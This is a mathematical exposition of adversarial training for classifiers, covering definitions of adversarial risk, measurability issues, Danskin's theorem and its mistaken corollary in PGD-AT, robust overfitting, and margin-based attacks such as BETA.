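Suppose a data point $x$ is 0 or 3, each with probability 1/2. The model is a single number $\theta$ with loss $(x-\theta)^2$, and the adversary may move each point by up to $\varepsilon = 1$.

At $\theta = 0$ the loss is $x^2$, which averages 4.5 on the unaltered data. The adversary can move the first point anywhere from −1 to 1, where the highest loss is 1, and the second anywhere from 2 to 4, where the highest loss is 16. The expected maximum loss is (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5. Averaging the loss after moving the points to 1 and 4 gives the same number.

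Suppose someone saves the points 1 and 4 as a new dataset and trains on it in the ordinary way. The best $\theta$ for those points is their mean, 2.5.

| $\theta$ | Where the adversary moves 0 and 3 | Adversarial risk | Average loss on the saved points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 4 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 1.5 | −1 and 4 | 6.25 | 3.25 |
| 2.5 | −1 and 4 | 7.25 | 2.25 |

The loss on the saved points falls to 2.25, but the adversarial risk at $\theta = 2.5$ is 7.25, because the adversary now moves the first point to −1 instead of 1. The adversarial risk is lowest at $\theta = 1.5$. PGD-AT searches for new perturbations on every batch, so it holds the altered points fixed for only one small step of $\theta$.

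In this case, ordinary training on one fixed dataset, the points −1 and 4, would find the robust solution, which is their mean, 1.5. Such worst-case distributions exist much more generally in binary classification. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove this for the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, prove it for many of the losses that training uses in place of the 0-1 loss. The robust classifier then also minimizes the ordinary expected loss on one fixed adversarial distribution.

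Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this may explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. It's unclear how well the result applies to real networks, since the classifier in the theorems can be any measurable function, and the worst-case distribution depends on the unknown true data distribution.

### Four definitions of adversarial risk

Theoretical papers define the adversary in several ways, and it isn't obvious that they all give the same expected loss. Pydi and Jog compare four definitions, taking $S(x)$ to be the closed ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$.

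| Definition | What the adversary chooses | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected supremum | The worst point in $S(x)$, separately for each example | $R_{\sup}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\sup_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\big]$ |
| Transport map | A rule $f$ that sends each example to one point in $S(x)$ | $R_{\text{map}}=\sup_{f}\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,f(x,y),y)\big]$ |
| Markov kernel | A rule $\kappa$ that gives each example a probability distribution over $S(x)$ | $R_{\text{ker}}=\sup_{\kappa}\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\kappa(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x',y)\big]$ |
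| ∞-Wasserstein | A new data distribution $\mathcal{D}'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $\mathcal{D}$ | $R_{W}=\sup_{\mathcal{D}'}\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}'}\big[L(\theta,x',y)\big]$ |

The supremum of the loss is the smallest number that the loss never exceeds. It is also the maximum if the loss reaches it at some point, but some losses never do. For example, suppose a loss equals $x$ when $x < 1$ and 0 when $x \geq 1$. On the interval from −1 to 1, its supremum is 1, which it approaches but never reaches.

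A transport map always sends the same example to the same place. PGD does this when it starts from the unaltered image. The map has to be measurable so that the moved examples have a well-defined distribution.

A Markov kernel lets the adversary randomise, as PGD does when it starts from a random point. In the example with $\theta = 0$, a kernel could send the data point 0 to −1 half the time and to 1 the other half, whereas a map must send it to a single point. The adversary gains nothing by splitting the point, because both destinations have a loss of 1. An average of several losses can't exceed the largest of them, so an adversary who already knows $\theta$ never needs to randomise.

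### The ∞-Wasserstein distance

The fourth definition starts from the data distribution as a whole and limits how far the adversary may shift it. A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. A plan for moving it is called a coupling, which is a joint distribution $\gamma$ of starting points $x$ and end points $x'$. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the longest move in the plan that keeps the longest move as short as possible:

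$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma} d(x,x')$$

Here $d$ is the distance between inputs, and "ess sup" is the largest distance moved, ignoring moves with total probability zero. For example, shifting a distribution on the points 0 and 3 to the points 1 and 4 moves each point by 1, so the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 1.

A budget on the average distance would describe a much stronger adversary. With an average budget of 1, the adversary could leave 0 alone and move 3 to 5, for a mean loss of (0 + 25)/2 = 12.5. This isn't even the worst case. Taking a share $p$ of the probability from the point 3 and moving it right by $1/p$ also uses an average of exactly 1, and gives a mean loss of

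$$10.5+\frac{1}{p}$$

At $p = 1/2$ this is 12.5, and at $p = 0.01$ it is 110.5. The adversary can make the loss arbitrarily large by moving a tiny share of the data extremely far. A norm ball prevents this because it limits how far each individual example can move.

Other Wasserstein distances lie between these two. The distance of order $q$ averages the $q$-th power of the distances moved and takes the $q$-th root. The distance between the distribution on 0 and 3 and the one on 0 and 5 is 1 for $q = 1$, 1.41 for $q = 2$ and 1.87 for $q = 10$, and it approaches 2 as $q$ grows. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that larger orders give more weight to the longest moves. In the limit, only the longest distance matters, however little probability is moved that far.

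Their survey covers the study of decisions that perform best under the worst distribution in some family. Adversarial training is an example in which the family consists of the distributions within $\varepsilon$ of the data. Pydi and Jog apply the distance to each label's inputs separately and keep the proportions of the labels fixed, so the adversary can alter a picture of a cat but can't relabel it as a dog.

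An equivalent test doesn't use couplings. The perturbed distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the original if, for every set of inputs, the set's probability under the perturbed distribution is no greater than the original probability of the inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the set. For example, if 5% of the data lie within $\varepsilon$ of a classifier's error region, the adversary can push at most 5% of the data into that region.

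### When the definitions agree

Pydi and Jog note that the definitions directly imply

$$R_{\text{map}}\le R_{\text{ker}}\le R_{W}$$

A map is a kernel that puts all its probability on one point, so kernels can do everything maps can. A kernel moves no example by more than $\varepsilon$, so the distribution it produces is within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

The expected supremum equals $R_W$ under a very weak condition on the loss, which every Borel function (explained in the next part) meets. Frank and Niles-Weed prove the same equality for Borel functions on Euclidean space. For all four definitions to agree, Pydi and Jog require the loss to be upper semicontinuous in $x$, meaning that wherever it jumps, it takes the higher value. Cross-entropy meets this requirement for a network with continuous layers, because it is then continuous in $x$.

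The proof compares $R_W$ and $R_{\sup}$ in both directions. If $\mathcal{D}'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mathcal{D}$, some coupling moves each $x$ to an $x'$ in $S(x)$. The loss at $x'$ is at most the supremum over $S(x)$, so averaging over the coupling gives $R_W\le R_{\sup}$.

For the other direction, the adversary picks a point in each $S(x)$ where the loss is within some small $\eta$ of the supremum. The new distribution has a mean loss of at least $R_{\sup}-\eta$, and $\eta$ can be as small as we like, so $R_W\ge R_{\sup}$.

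The second argument has a gap, because the choices for different inputs might not form a measurable map. Suppose every point in $S(x)$ gives the same loss. The adversary could then move the inputs in some set left and the rest right, where the set is so irregular that it has no probability. Each choice would be optimal on its own, but the moved data would have no distribution. Measurable selection theorems fill this gap by showing that the adversary can always make near-optimal choices that form a measurable map.

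Upper semicontinuity lets the adversary reach the supremum exactly. The near-optimal map in the proof doesn't need it and is itself a valid transport map, so all four risks seem to be equal for Borel losses too, even when no map attains the common value. Pydi and Jog don't state this for general losses, but it is consistent with their theorem that, for the 0-1 loss, the map, ∞-Wasserstein and supremum definitions agree for any Borel error region.

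So for a typical image classifier, the adversarial risk is the same whether we describe the adversary as moving points, randomising or shifting the whole distribution.

### When the expectation is well defined

The expected supremum exists only if, for every number $t$, the event that the worst-case loss exceeds $t$ has a probability. Some sets of inputs have no probability, but Borel sets always do. These are the sets one can build from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. A function is Borel if, for every $t$, the inputs where it exceeds $t$ form a Borel set.

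The worst-case loss at $x$ exceeds $t$ exactly when $S(x)$ contains a point whose loss exceeds $t$. For balls, this gives

$$\Big\{x:\sup_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)>t\Big\}=\{x: L(\theta,x,y)>t\}^{\oplus\varepsilon}$$

where $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ is the set $A$ together with everything within $\varepsilon$ of one of its points. If $L$ is Borel, the set before expansion is Borel, but Pydi and Jog show that the expanded set need not be.

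Their counterexample uses the known fact that a Borel set in the plane can have a non-Borel shadow on a line. It starts with such a set inside a square of side $2\varepsilon$ and wraps the square onto half a cylinder of radius $\varepsilon$. Every point of the wrapped set is exactly $\varepsilon$ from the cylinder's axis, so a closed ball of radius $\varepsilon$ centred on the axis touches the half-cylinder only in the cross-section through the ball's centre. The axis points whose balls touch the set therefore form a copy of the shadow. If a classifier made errors exactly on the wrapped set, the points on the axis that the adversary could turn into errors would not form a Borel set.

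Continuous losses don't have this problem, which comes from taking a supremum over uncountably many points. The supremum of a continuous function over a ball equals its supremum over the perturbations in the ball with rational coordinates. There are only countably many of these, and the supremum of countably many Borel functions is Borel.

This argument doesn't cover the 0-1 loss, which jumps at the decision boundary, and an arbitrary Borel classifier can have an error region like the one on the cylinder. But a network with continuous logits has a simple error region. For two classes, the region is closed if ties count as errors and open if they don't, and it stays closed or open when expanded by a closed ball. The problem arises mainly in theory, where the classifier may be any Borel function. It doesn't arise with digital images, since an 8-bit image has only finitely many possible values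 and the expectation is a finite sum.

### Ways to repair the definition

One fix is to use open balls, which exclude their boundary. The expanded set is then a union of open balls, which is always open and therefore Borel. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification*, prove that an optimal robust classifier with Borel decision rules exists for both open and closed balls. Only the closed ball, which PGD clips to, allows a move of exactly $\varepsilon$. For example, if $\varepsilon = 1$, a data point is at 0 and the errors begin at 1, the adversary can cause an error with the closed ball but not with the open one.

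Another fix keeps the closed ball and assigns probabilities to more sets, namely the universally measurable ones. A set S is universally measurable if, for every data distribution, there is a Borel set B such that S and B differ only inside a Borel set of probability zero. S then has the same probability as B. Pydi and Jog show that the expansion of a Borel set is universally measurable, so the expected supremum is well defined.

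Some proofs expand a set several times in a row, so every expansion must be measurable. *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) shows that in Euclidean space, expanding a universally measurable set gives another universally measurable set. Frank and Niles-Weed extend this result from sets to functions. Awasthi and colleagues had to correct their published paper, partly because it made a mistaken claim about measurability in general metric spaces.

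A simpler fix replaces the expanded set with the set of inputs whose distance from $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$. This set is always closed, but it can be slightly too large. For example, if $A$ is the interval from 0 to 1 without the point 0, the input $-\varepsilon$ has distance $\varepsilon$ from $A$, but no move of size at most $\varepsilon$ gets it into $A$. Pydi and Jog prove that the extra points have zero volume, so the fix doesn't change the risk if the data have a probability density.

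The results for Lebesgue-measurable losses, a wider class than Borel, also seem to need data with a density. Suppose all the data lie on a line in the plane, and the errors lie on a parallel line exactly $\varepsilon$ away. Each data point can reach only one point on the second line, the one directly opposite. The set of errors has zero area, so it is Lebesgue measurable however irregular it is. But the data points that can reach an error form a shifted copy of that set, which may be too irregular to have a defined probability.

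### Perturbation sets that are not balls

If $S(x)$ can be any set, even a simple classifier can have an undefined adversarial risk. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) gives an example with data spread evenly between 0 and 2 and a classifier that splits them at 1. The adversary can move $x$ to $x+1$ if $x$ is in a non-measurable set $M$ between 0 and 1, and cannot move it otherwise. It can therefore change the classifier's answer on exactly the inputs in $M$, and $M$ has no well-defined probability. The paper also gives a version in which every $S(x)$ is an open interval containing $x$, so the risk can be undefined even when each set is well behaved on its own.

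The risk is well defined if every $S(x)$ is open and the sets are symmetric, meaning that $x$ can reach $z$ whenever $z$ can reach $x$. With symmetry, the inputs that can reach an error at $z$ are exactly those in $S(z)$. The set of inputs that can reach at least one error is then a union of open sets, so it is open and therefore measurable.

Perturbation sets used in practice often lack this symmetry. Wang and colleagues, for example, use smaller perturbations on examples that the model gets right only narrowly. If one input has a radius of 8, another has a radius of 4, and they are 6 apart, then the second is in the first's perturbation set but not vice versa. This asymmetry doesn't matter for a continuous loss as long as the radius is a measurable function of the example, because one can write each perturbation as the radius times a point in the unit ball, and the argument with rational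 coordinates still works. The pixel range is also harmless, because it restricts every image to the same box, and whether two images in the box are within $\varepsilon$ of each other doesn't depend on which one is perturbed.

### What the code computes

The exact objective contains an expectation over $\mathcal{D}$ and a true maximum, and PGD-AT has neither. It works with $N$ training examples, whose average worst-case loss is

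$$\hat\rho(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(\theta,x',y_i)$$

Even this is more than the code computes. The search starts at a random perturbation $u$ and returns $\delta^K(x_i,y_i,u)$ after $K$ steps, so the average that training actually lowers is

$$\tilde\rho(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[L\big(\theta,\,x_i+\delta^K(x_i,y_i,u),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

Each batch gives a noisy estimate of $\tilde\rho$ from a few examples, with one random start for each. $\hat\rho$ needs no measurability condition, because a sum over $N$ examples always exists.

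The average over $u$ appears only because PGD's search for the maximum loss in $S(x)$ is imperfect. PGD-AT isn't designed to minimize the average loss in $S(x)$, as some other methods are. Suppose that on some image PGD reaches a peak with loss 5 from 30% of its random starts and a peak with loss 4 from the rest. The average over starts is 4.3, while the maximum is at least 5. If PGD found the maximum from every start, the average over $u$ would make no difference and $\tilde\rho$ would equal $\hat\rho$. In general $\tilde\rho\le\hat\rho$.

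Using a finite sample introduces a separate error. For a $\theta$ chosen without looking at the training examples, $\hat\rho(\theta)$ is right on average. But training chooses $\theta$ to make the loss small on those particular examples. Averaged over possible training sets, the lowest value it can reach satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\theta\hat\rho(\theta)\Big]\le\min_\theta\rho(\theta)$$

Both errors therefore tend to make the training loss lower than the true adversarial risk. To detect an imperfect search, one can run a stronger attack on the same images. Running the same attack on new images shows how much the model has fitted its particular training examples.

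### How many examples are enough?

Ashtiani and colleagues give conditions under which the training average is close to the expectation for the adversarial 0-1 loss. Under this loss, an example is an error if the classifier mislabels $x$ or gives some point in $S(x)$ a different label from the one it gives $x$. The inputs that meet the second condition form the classifier's margin area.

Their bound uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of sets is. For classifiers, it is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Let $v$ be the VC dimension of the classifiers plus that of their margin areas. Up to logarithmic factors, it is then enough to have

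$$N\approx\frac{v\log v+\log(1/p)}{\eta^2}$$

examples for the training average to be within $\eta$ of the expectation for every classifier in the family at once, with probability at least $1-p$. This assumes exact maxima.

The choice of $S$ changes the margin areas, so the same classifiers may need far more data for one perturbation set than for another. In an extreme case from 2019, Montasser and colleagues constructed a family of classifiers with VC dimension 1, the lowest nontrivial value, and showed that no method restricted to choosing from that family can reliably learn it under adversarial loss, even when $S(x)$ is a ball. Without an adversary, a finite VC dimension is always enough for reliable learning. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that some data distributions require more examples for robust learning than for ordinary learning.

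Some of this extra data can be unlabelled, because whether an input lies in the margin area depends on the classifier's predictions. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that if some classifier in the family has zero adversarial risk, a learner that knows the distribution of unlabelled inputs needs only about as many labelled examples as in ordinary learning. Knowing that distribution exactly is a strong assumption, and bounds of this kind are usually too loose to predict how a large network will behave, so experiments are needed to measure the gap in practice.

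### Robust overfitting

The gap between robustness on training images and on test images is large. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robustness on test images peaks partway through PGD-AT and then declines, while the loss on altered training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, the error rate on PGD-altered test images fell to a low of 43.2% and then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

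Robust overfitting also occurred on three other image datasets, including ImageNet, and with both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ balls. In robust overfitting, the network does worse on new images even if the attack stays the same. This differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the weak attack it trains on but fails against a stronger one.

The result also casts doubt on some earlier comparisons between training methods. Rice, Wong and Kolter found that plain PGD-AT with early stopping matched the gains of almost all recent improvements to it. Used alone, several standard remedies for overfitting, including data augmentation, did not significantly improve on early stopping. Using the test images to choose when to stop slightly inflates the result, so a fair comparison needs a separate validation set.

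Later work reduced the problem without relying only on early stopping. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu, Xia and Wang found that the gap between training and test robustness is smaller when small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss, so they perturb both the weights and the inputs during training. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found that augmentation helps substantially when combined with averaging the network's weights over training. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 60.07% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 without extra data.

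## Does training on the examples PGD finds reduce the objective?

Each update in PGD-AT holds a perturbation fixed and changes $\theta$ to lower the loss there. But the objective is the highest loss anywhere in $S$, and lowering the loss at one point may raise it at another. Mądry and colleagues justified the update with Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s about differentiating a maximum. They drew too strong a conclusion from the theorem, and neural networks don't fully meet its conditions. PGD-AT usually works anyway, for reasons that theory explains only in simple models.

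### Danskin's theorem

For one example $(x,y)$, let $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ be the worst-case loss. The theorem has three conditions:

- $S$ is nonempty and compact, which here means closed and bounded. Norm balls qualify.
- The loss is continuous, and differentiable in $\theta$ for every $\delta$ in $S$.
- The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together.

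Let $S^*(\theta)$ be the set of maximisers, the perturbations that reach the highest loss. When $\theta$ moves in a direction $h$, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h^\top\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Only the maximisers matter, because a small enough change in the parameters cannot turn a perturbation with a clearly lower loss into a maximiser. Among the maximisers, the one whose loss rises fastest (or falls slowest) determines the new maximum.

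If there is a single maximiser $\delta^*$, then $\phi$ is differentiable and

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

So we can treat the adversarial example as fixed when differentiating, even though the worst perturbation changes with $\theta$. For example, let $\theta$ and $\delta$ be single numbers, let $S$ be the interval from −1 to 1, and let the loss be $\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$. When $\theta$ is also in $S$, the maximiser is $\delta=\theta$ and the worst-case loss is $\theta^2/2$. At $\theta=0.6$, this loss is 0.18.

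| New $\theta$ | Loss at the old perturbation, 0.6 | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.125 |
| 0.59 | 0.174 | 0.17405 |

Holding the perturbation fixed gives an error of 0.005 for a step of 0.1 and 0.00005 for a step of 0.01. The error shrinks with the square of the step, so it doesn't affect the derivative.

### The mistaken corollary

Mądry and colleagues also claimed that if $g$ is a nonzero gradient at any maximiser, then $-g$ is a descent direction for $\phi$, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof puts $h=g$ into the theorem and gets $\phi'(\theta;g)\ge g^\top g>0$.

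This shows that the worst-case loss rises along $+g$, but not that it falls along $-g$. That would follow if the worst-case loss were differentiable. However, a maximum of several functions can have a kink, where it rises in both directions, as $|\theta|$ does at zero.

The error went unnoticed for several years, until Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showing that the step can increase the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. Cevher, a co-author, gives a one-dimensional version in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The loss is $\theta\delta$ and $S$ is the interval from −1 to 1, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$ every perturbation in $S$ maximises the loss. Choosing $\delta=1$ gives a gradient of 1, so gradient descent moves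 $\theta$ below zero and the worst-case loss rises.

No step could have reduced the objective there, because $\theta=0$ is already the minimum. With two parameters, the update can fail to reduce the objective even when another direction would. Suppose perturbations A and B are both maximisers, with loss gradients $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(-1,1)$. The table gives the change in each loss per unit of step size.

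| Direction of the step | Loss at A | Loss at B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-a=(-1,0)$ | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| $-b=(1,-1)$ | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Minus the average of $a$ and $b$, $(0,-0.5)$ | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| $(-0.2,-0.4)$ | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Training on either A or B alone raises the loss at the other. Averaging the two gradients doesn't lower the maximum either. By Danskin's theorem, $-g$ is a descent direction only if $g$ has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximiser.

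### Combining several gradients

The direction in the last row comes from the convex hull of $a$ and $b$, the set of all their weighted averages. The shortest vector in the hull is $v=0.6a+0.4b=(0.2,0.4)$. Every gradient $g$ in the hull satisfies $g^\top v\ge v^\top v$, since otherwise moving $v$ slightly towards $g$ would make it shorter. A step along $-v$ therefore lowers the loss at all the maximisers. If the shortest vector is zero, no descent direction exists.

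Latorre and colleagues call their method Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It runs as follows, in the notation of *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts it to text:

1. Run PGD from $M$ different starting points, to get $M$ perturbed versions of the batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss for each version, giving $g_1,\dots,g_M$.
3. Find the weights $\alpha_m$, nonnegative and adding up to 1, that make $\lVert\sum_m\alpha_m g_m\rVert_2$ smallest.
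4. Step in the opposite direction to that weighted average, after scaling it to length 1.

The method needs $M$ searches per batch instead of one, and it can only take account of maximisers that those searches find.

Latorre and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster with DDi than with PGD early in training, and that training was more stable. These networks used smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's values using their mean and variance over the batch. They acknowledge that PGD training still performs better on networks that combine batch normalisation with ReLU, the usual activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. They say current theory can't explain why.

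The counterexample disproves the corollary but doesn't show that the mistake makes PGD-AT much worse in practice. Batch normalisation complicates the problem further because it makes an example's loss depend on the rest of its batch, so the worst-case perturbation can't generally be chosen for each example separately.

Later results on text give reason for caution in measuring such gains. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* applies DDi to a film-review classifier, perturbing the vectors that represent the words. When an attack replaced words with synonyms, the DDi model was 61.1% accurate, compared with 20.4% for an ordinary model.

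Most of the gain was false, because scaling every gradient to length 1 had made the model extremely confident, with an average confidence of 99.97% on unaltered reviews, and this disrupted the attack's search. When the attacker rescaled the logits to undo the overconfidence, accuracy dropped to 23.1%. With five or seven PGD steps during training instead of three, DDi's accuracy after rescaling rose to about 31%, compared with 25.2% for a PGD-trained model that also used scaled gradients.

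### Why the update can still work

Training tends to move $\theta$ towards kinks in $\phi$, where maximisers tie exactly, because it pushes down the highest peak until another is equally high. A randomly chosen $\theta$ would almost never sit on a kink. Danskin's theorem also implies that $\phi$ is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded near any point, and such functions are differentiable at almost every $\theta$.

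Cevher argues that maximisers are typically not unique, because PGD runs from different starts end far apart with similar losses. Similar losses are evidence of near ties, which is a weaker claim than exact ties. If the loss at B is lower than at A by a small gap, a step along $-a$ that is smaller than the gap (in the units of the table) still lowers the maximum, so a near tie causes trouble only at larger learning rates.

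Even at an exact tie, a bad step needn't spoil the steps that follow. Continue the example with A and B, with losses that are linear in $\theta$ and a search that always finds the current maximum:

| Step | Direction | Loss at A | Loss at B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $-a$ | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | $-b$ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | $-a$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | $-b$ | 0 | −2 | 0 |
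| 5 | $-a$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The worst-case loss rises at first but is lower after five steps. Three steps along $-a$ and two along $-b$ equal five steps along the best direction, $(-0.2,-0.4)$, so the plain update ends at the same point as if it had followed that direction throughout. Real losses aren't linear, but the example shows how PGD-AT can make steady progress without lowering the objective at every step.

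Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on PGD's training examples fell steadily, which is evidence that training reduces the objective. But that loss can also fall when the search misses the worst perturbations, as it does in catastrophic overfitting. Their networks also kept most of their measured robustness under later, stronger attacks, which is better evidence.

### Kinks in the network

The theorem requires the gradient to be continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$. It isn't when the network uses ReLU or max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest of several values, because both put kinks in the network's output. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks have measure zero, so training should never land exactly on one.

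That is reasonable for inputs drawn at random, but the adversary chooses its inputs by maximising the loss, and the maximum may lie on a kink. Suppose $\theta$ and $\delta$ are single numbers and the loss is

$$1+\theta-2|\delta-\theta|$$

The maximiser is $\delta=\theta$, where the loss has its kink, and the worst-case loss is $1+\theta$. Gradient descent should therefore lower $\theta$. If the search stops just below the peak, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $1-2=-1$, so descent raises $\theta$ instead. If it stops just above the peak, the gradient is $1+2=3$, so descent correctly lowers $\theta$. A ReLU network can represent this loss exactly. How often real networks behave like this is an open question, and the poor results of DDi on ReLU networks suggest that smoothness doesn't explain why PGD-AT works.

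### Searches that miss the maximum

Danskin's theorem is about the global maximum, but PGD usually returns a local one. Mądry and colleagues suggest considering a smaller set $S'$ in which the local maximum is also the global one, and applying the theorem there. The update then makes progress against an adversary restricted to $S'$. But $S'$ may change at every step, and progress against this restricted adversary doesn't imply progress against one that can use all of $S$.

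In the earlier example, suppose A has a loss of 5 and B a loss of 4. A is now the unique maximiser, so ties are not a problem. If the search finds only B, the update follows $-b$, which raises the loss at A and therefore the objective. Reducing the learning rate makes the increase smaller but doesn't reverse it.

Liang and colleagues likewise warn that the update can be misleading if the perturbations are far from optimal, and note that people usually stop the search early. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says the theorem doesn't strictly apply to an inexact search, but that training still tends to give good robustness to the kind of perturbation used in training. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that the quality of the inner search directly affects final robustness, so training needs a way to measure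 that quality.

### Should the attacker and defender use different losses?

Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy may miss a misclassification. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) centres its criticism on this problem. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so the defender can soundly reduce errors by lowering it, but an attacker who raises it does not necessarily cause an error.

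An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can pick a perturbation that leaves the classification correct over one that makes it wrong. Suppose there are ten classes, and under one perturbation the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.11 and each wrong label about 0.099. The classifier is still right, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. Under another perturbation, it gives the correct label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51. The classifier is then wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71.

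With two classes this can't happen, because cross-entropy rises exactly when the correct label's lead shrinks. With more classes, Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker maximise the negative margin, the logit of a wrong label minus the logit of the correct one:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \max_{j\ne y}\ \big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

The perturbation causes an error if this maximum is positive, and no perturbation in $S$ does if it is negative. The defender still minimises cross-entropy at the perturbation the attacker finds, so the game is "non-zero-sum" because the two sides no longer optimise the same quantity.

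The BETA attack runs a separate search for each wrong label and keeps the perturbation with the largest negative margin. On CIFAR-10, it runs nine searches per image, and each can still get stuck at a local maximum.

Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that using cross-entropy for both the attack and the training "voids all guarantees" on robustness. The earlier bound still holds, so the share of examples open to attack is at most $\rho/0.69$, where $\rho$ is the adversarial risk. Their objection matters when the risk stays high, as it does on CIFAR-10, because the bound is then weak and the perturbations used in training may not be the ones that cause errors.

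The experiments used a ResNet-18, a medium-sized image classifier, trained with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. The table compares the best checkpoint, chosen on separate validation images, with the last one. The number after each training method is the number of search steps.

| Training | Checkpoint | Unaltered images | 40-step PGD | BETA attack | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | Best | 83.71% | 45.91% | 43.64% | 44.36% |
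| PGD, 10 | Last | 83.21% | 39.45% | 40.21% | 42.62% |
| BETA, 10 | Best | 85.37% | 45.22% | 44.54% | 44.32% |
| BETA, 10 | Last | 85.30% | 45.00% | 44.36% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 | Best | 82.11% | 49.20% | 46.91% | 45.27% |
| BETA, 20 | Last | 81.72% | 48.70% | 45.90% | 45.25% |

BETA training almost eliminates robust overfitting. With ten steps, its accuracy barely changes between the best and last checkpoints. But at the best checkpoint it is about level with PGD training, and the ten-step networks differ by only 0.04 percentage points under Auto-PGD. BETA's advantage at the last checkpoint ranges from 5.6 points under the PGD attack to 1.5 under Auto-PGD. The exact size of this advantage is uncertain because Auto-PGD, normally the stronger attack, oddly does less damage than plain PGD to the last PGD-trained checkpoint.

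Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of the attacker's loss. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because perturbing the weights also reduces robust overfitting without changing that loss.

The case for the margin is stronger in evaluation. On nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's. The targeted version of Auto-PGD, which also compares logits, came equally close.

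Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, make a similar change for two classes. The usual loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the correct label's lead. Their attacker instead maximises $-\ln(1+e^{z})$, a lower bound on the 0-1 loss. Both losses have the same maximisers, but the new one keeps a useful gradient when the network is confident. At $z=10$, the usual loss has a slope of about −0.00005 and the new one a slope of about −1. In their experiments, the change had no significant effect on the trained networks' test performance. Its main benefit is making the attack easier to analyse.

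### When does training converge?

In the worst case, an attacker and a defender who each respond optimally to the other's last move never converge. Balcan and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* for a linear classifier on simple data with robust and non-robust features. The game still has a unique equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

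Retraining a classifier completely after each attack can produce a cycle, even with one non-robust feature. Suppose the feature's value is $0.1y$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the adversary may shift it by up to 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary shifts it to $-0.2y$. A classifier trained on the shifted data gives it a negative weight, so the adversary shifts it to $0.4y$ instead, and retraining makes the weight positive again. The robust choice is a weight of zero. PGD-AT takes only one small step of $\theta$ between attacks, so in this example the weight would stay near zero instead of swinging widely.

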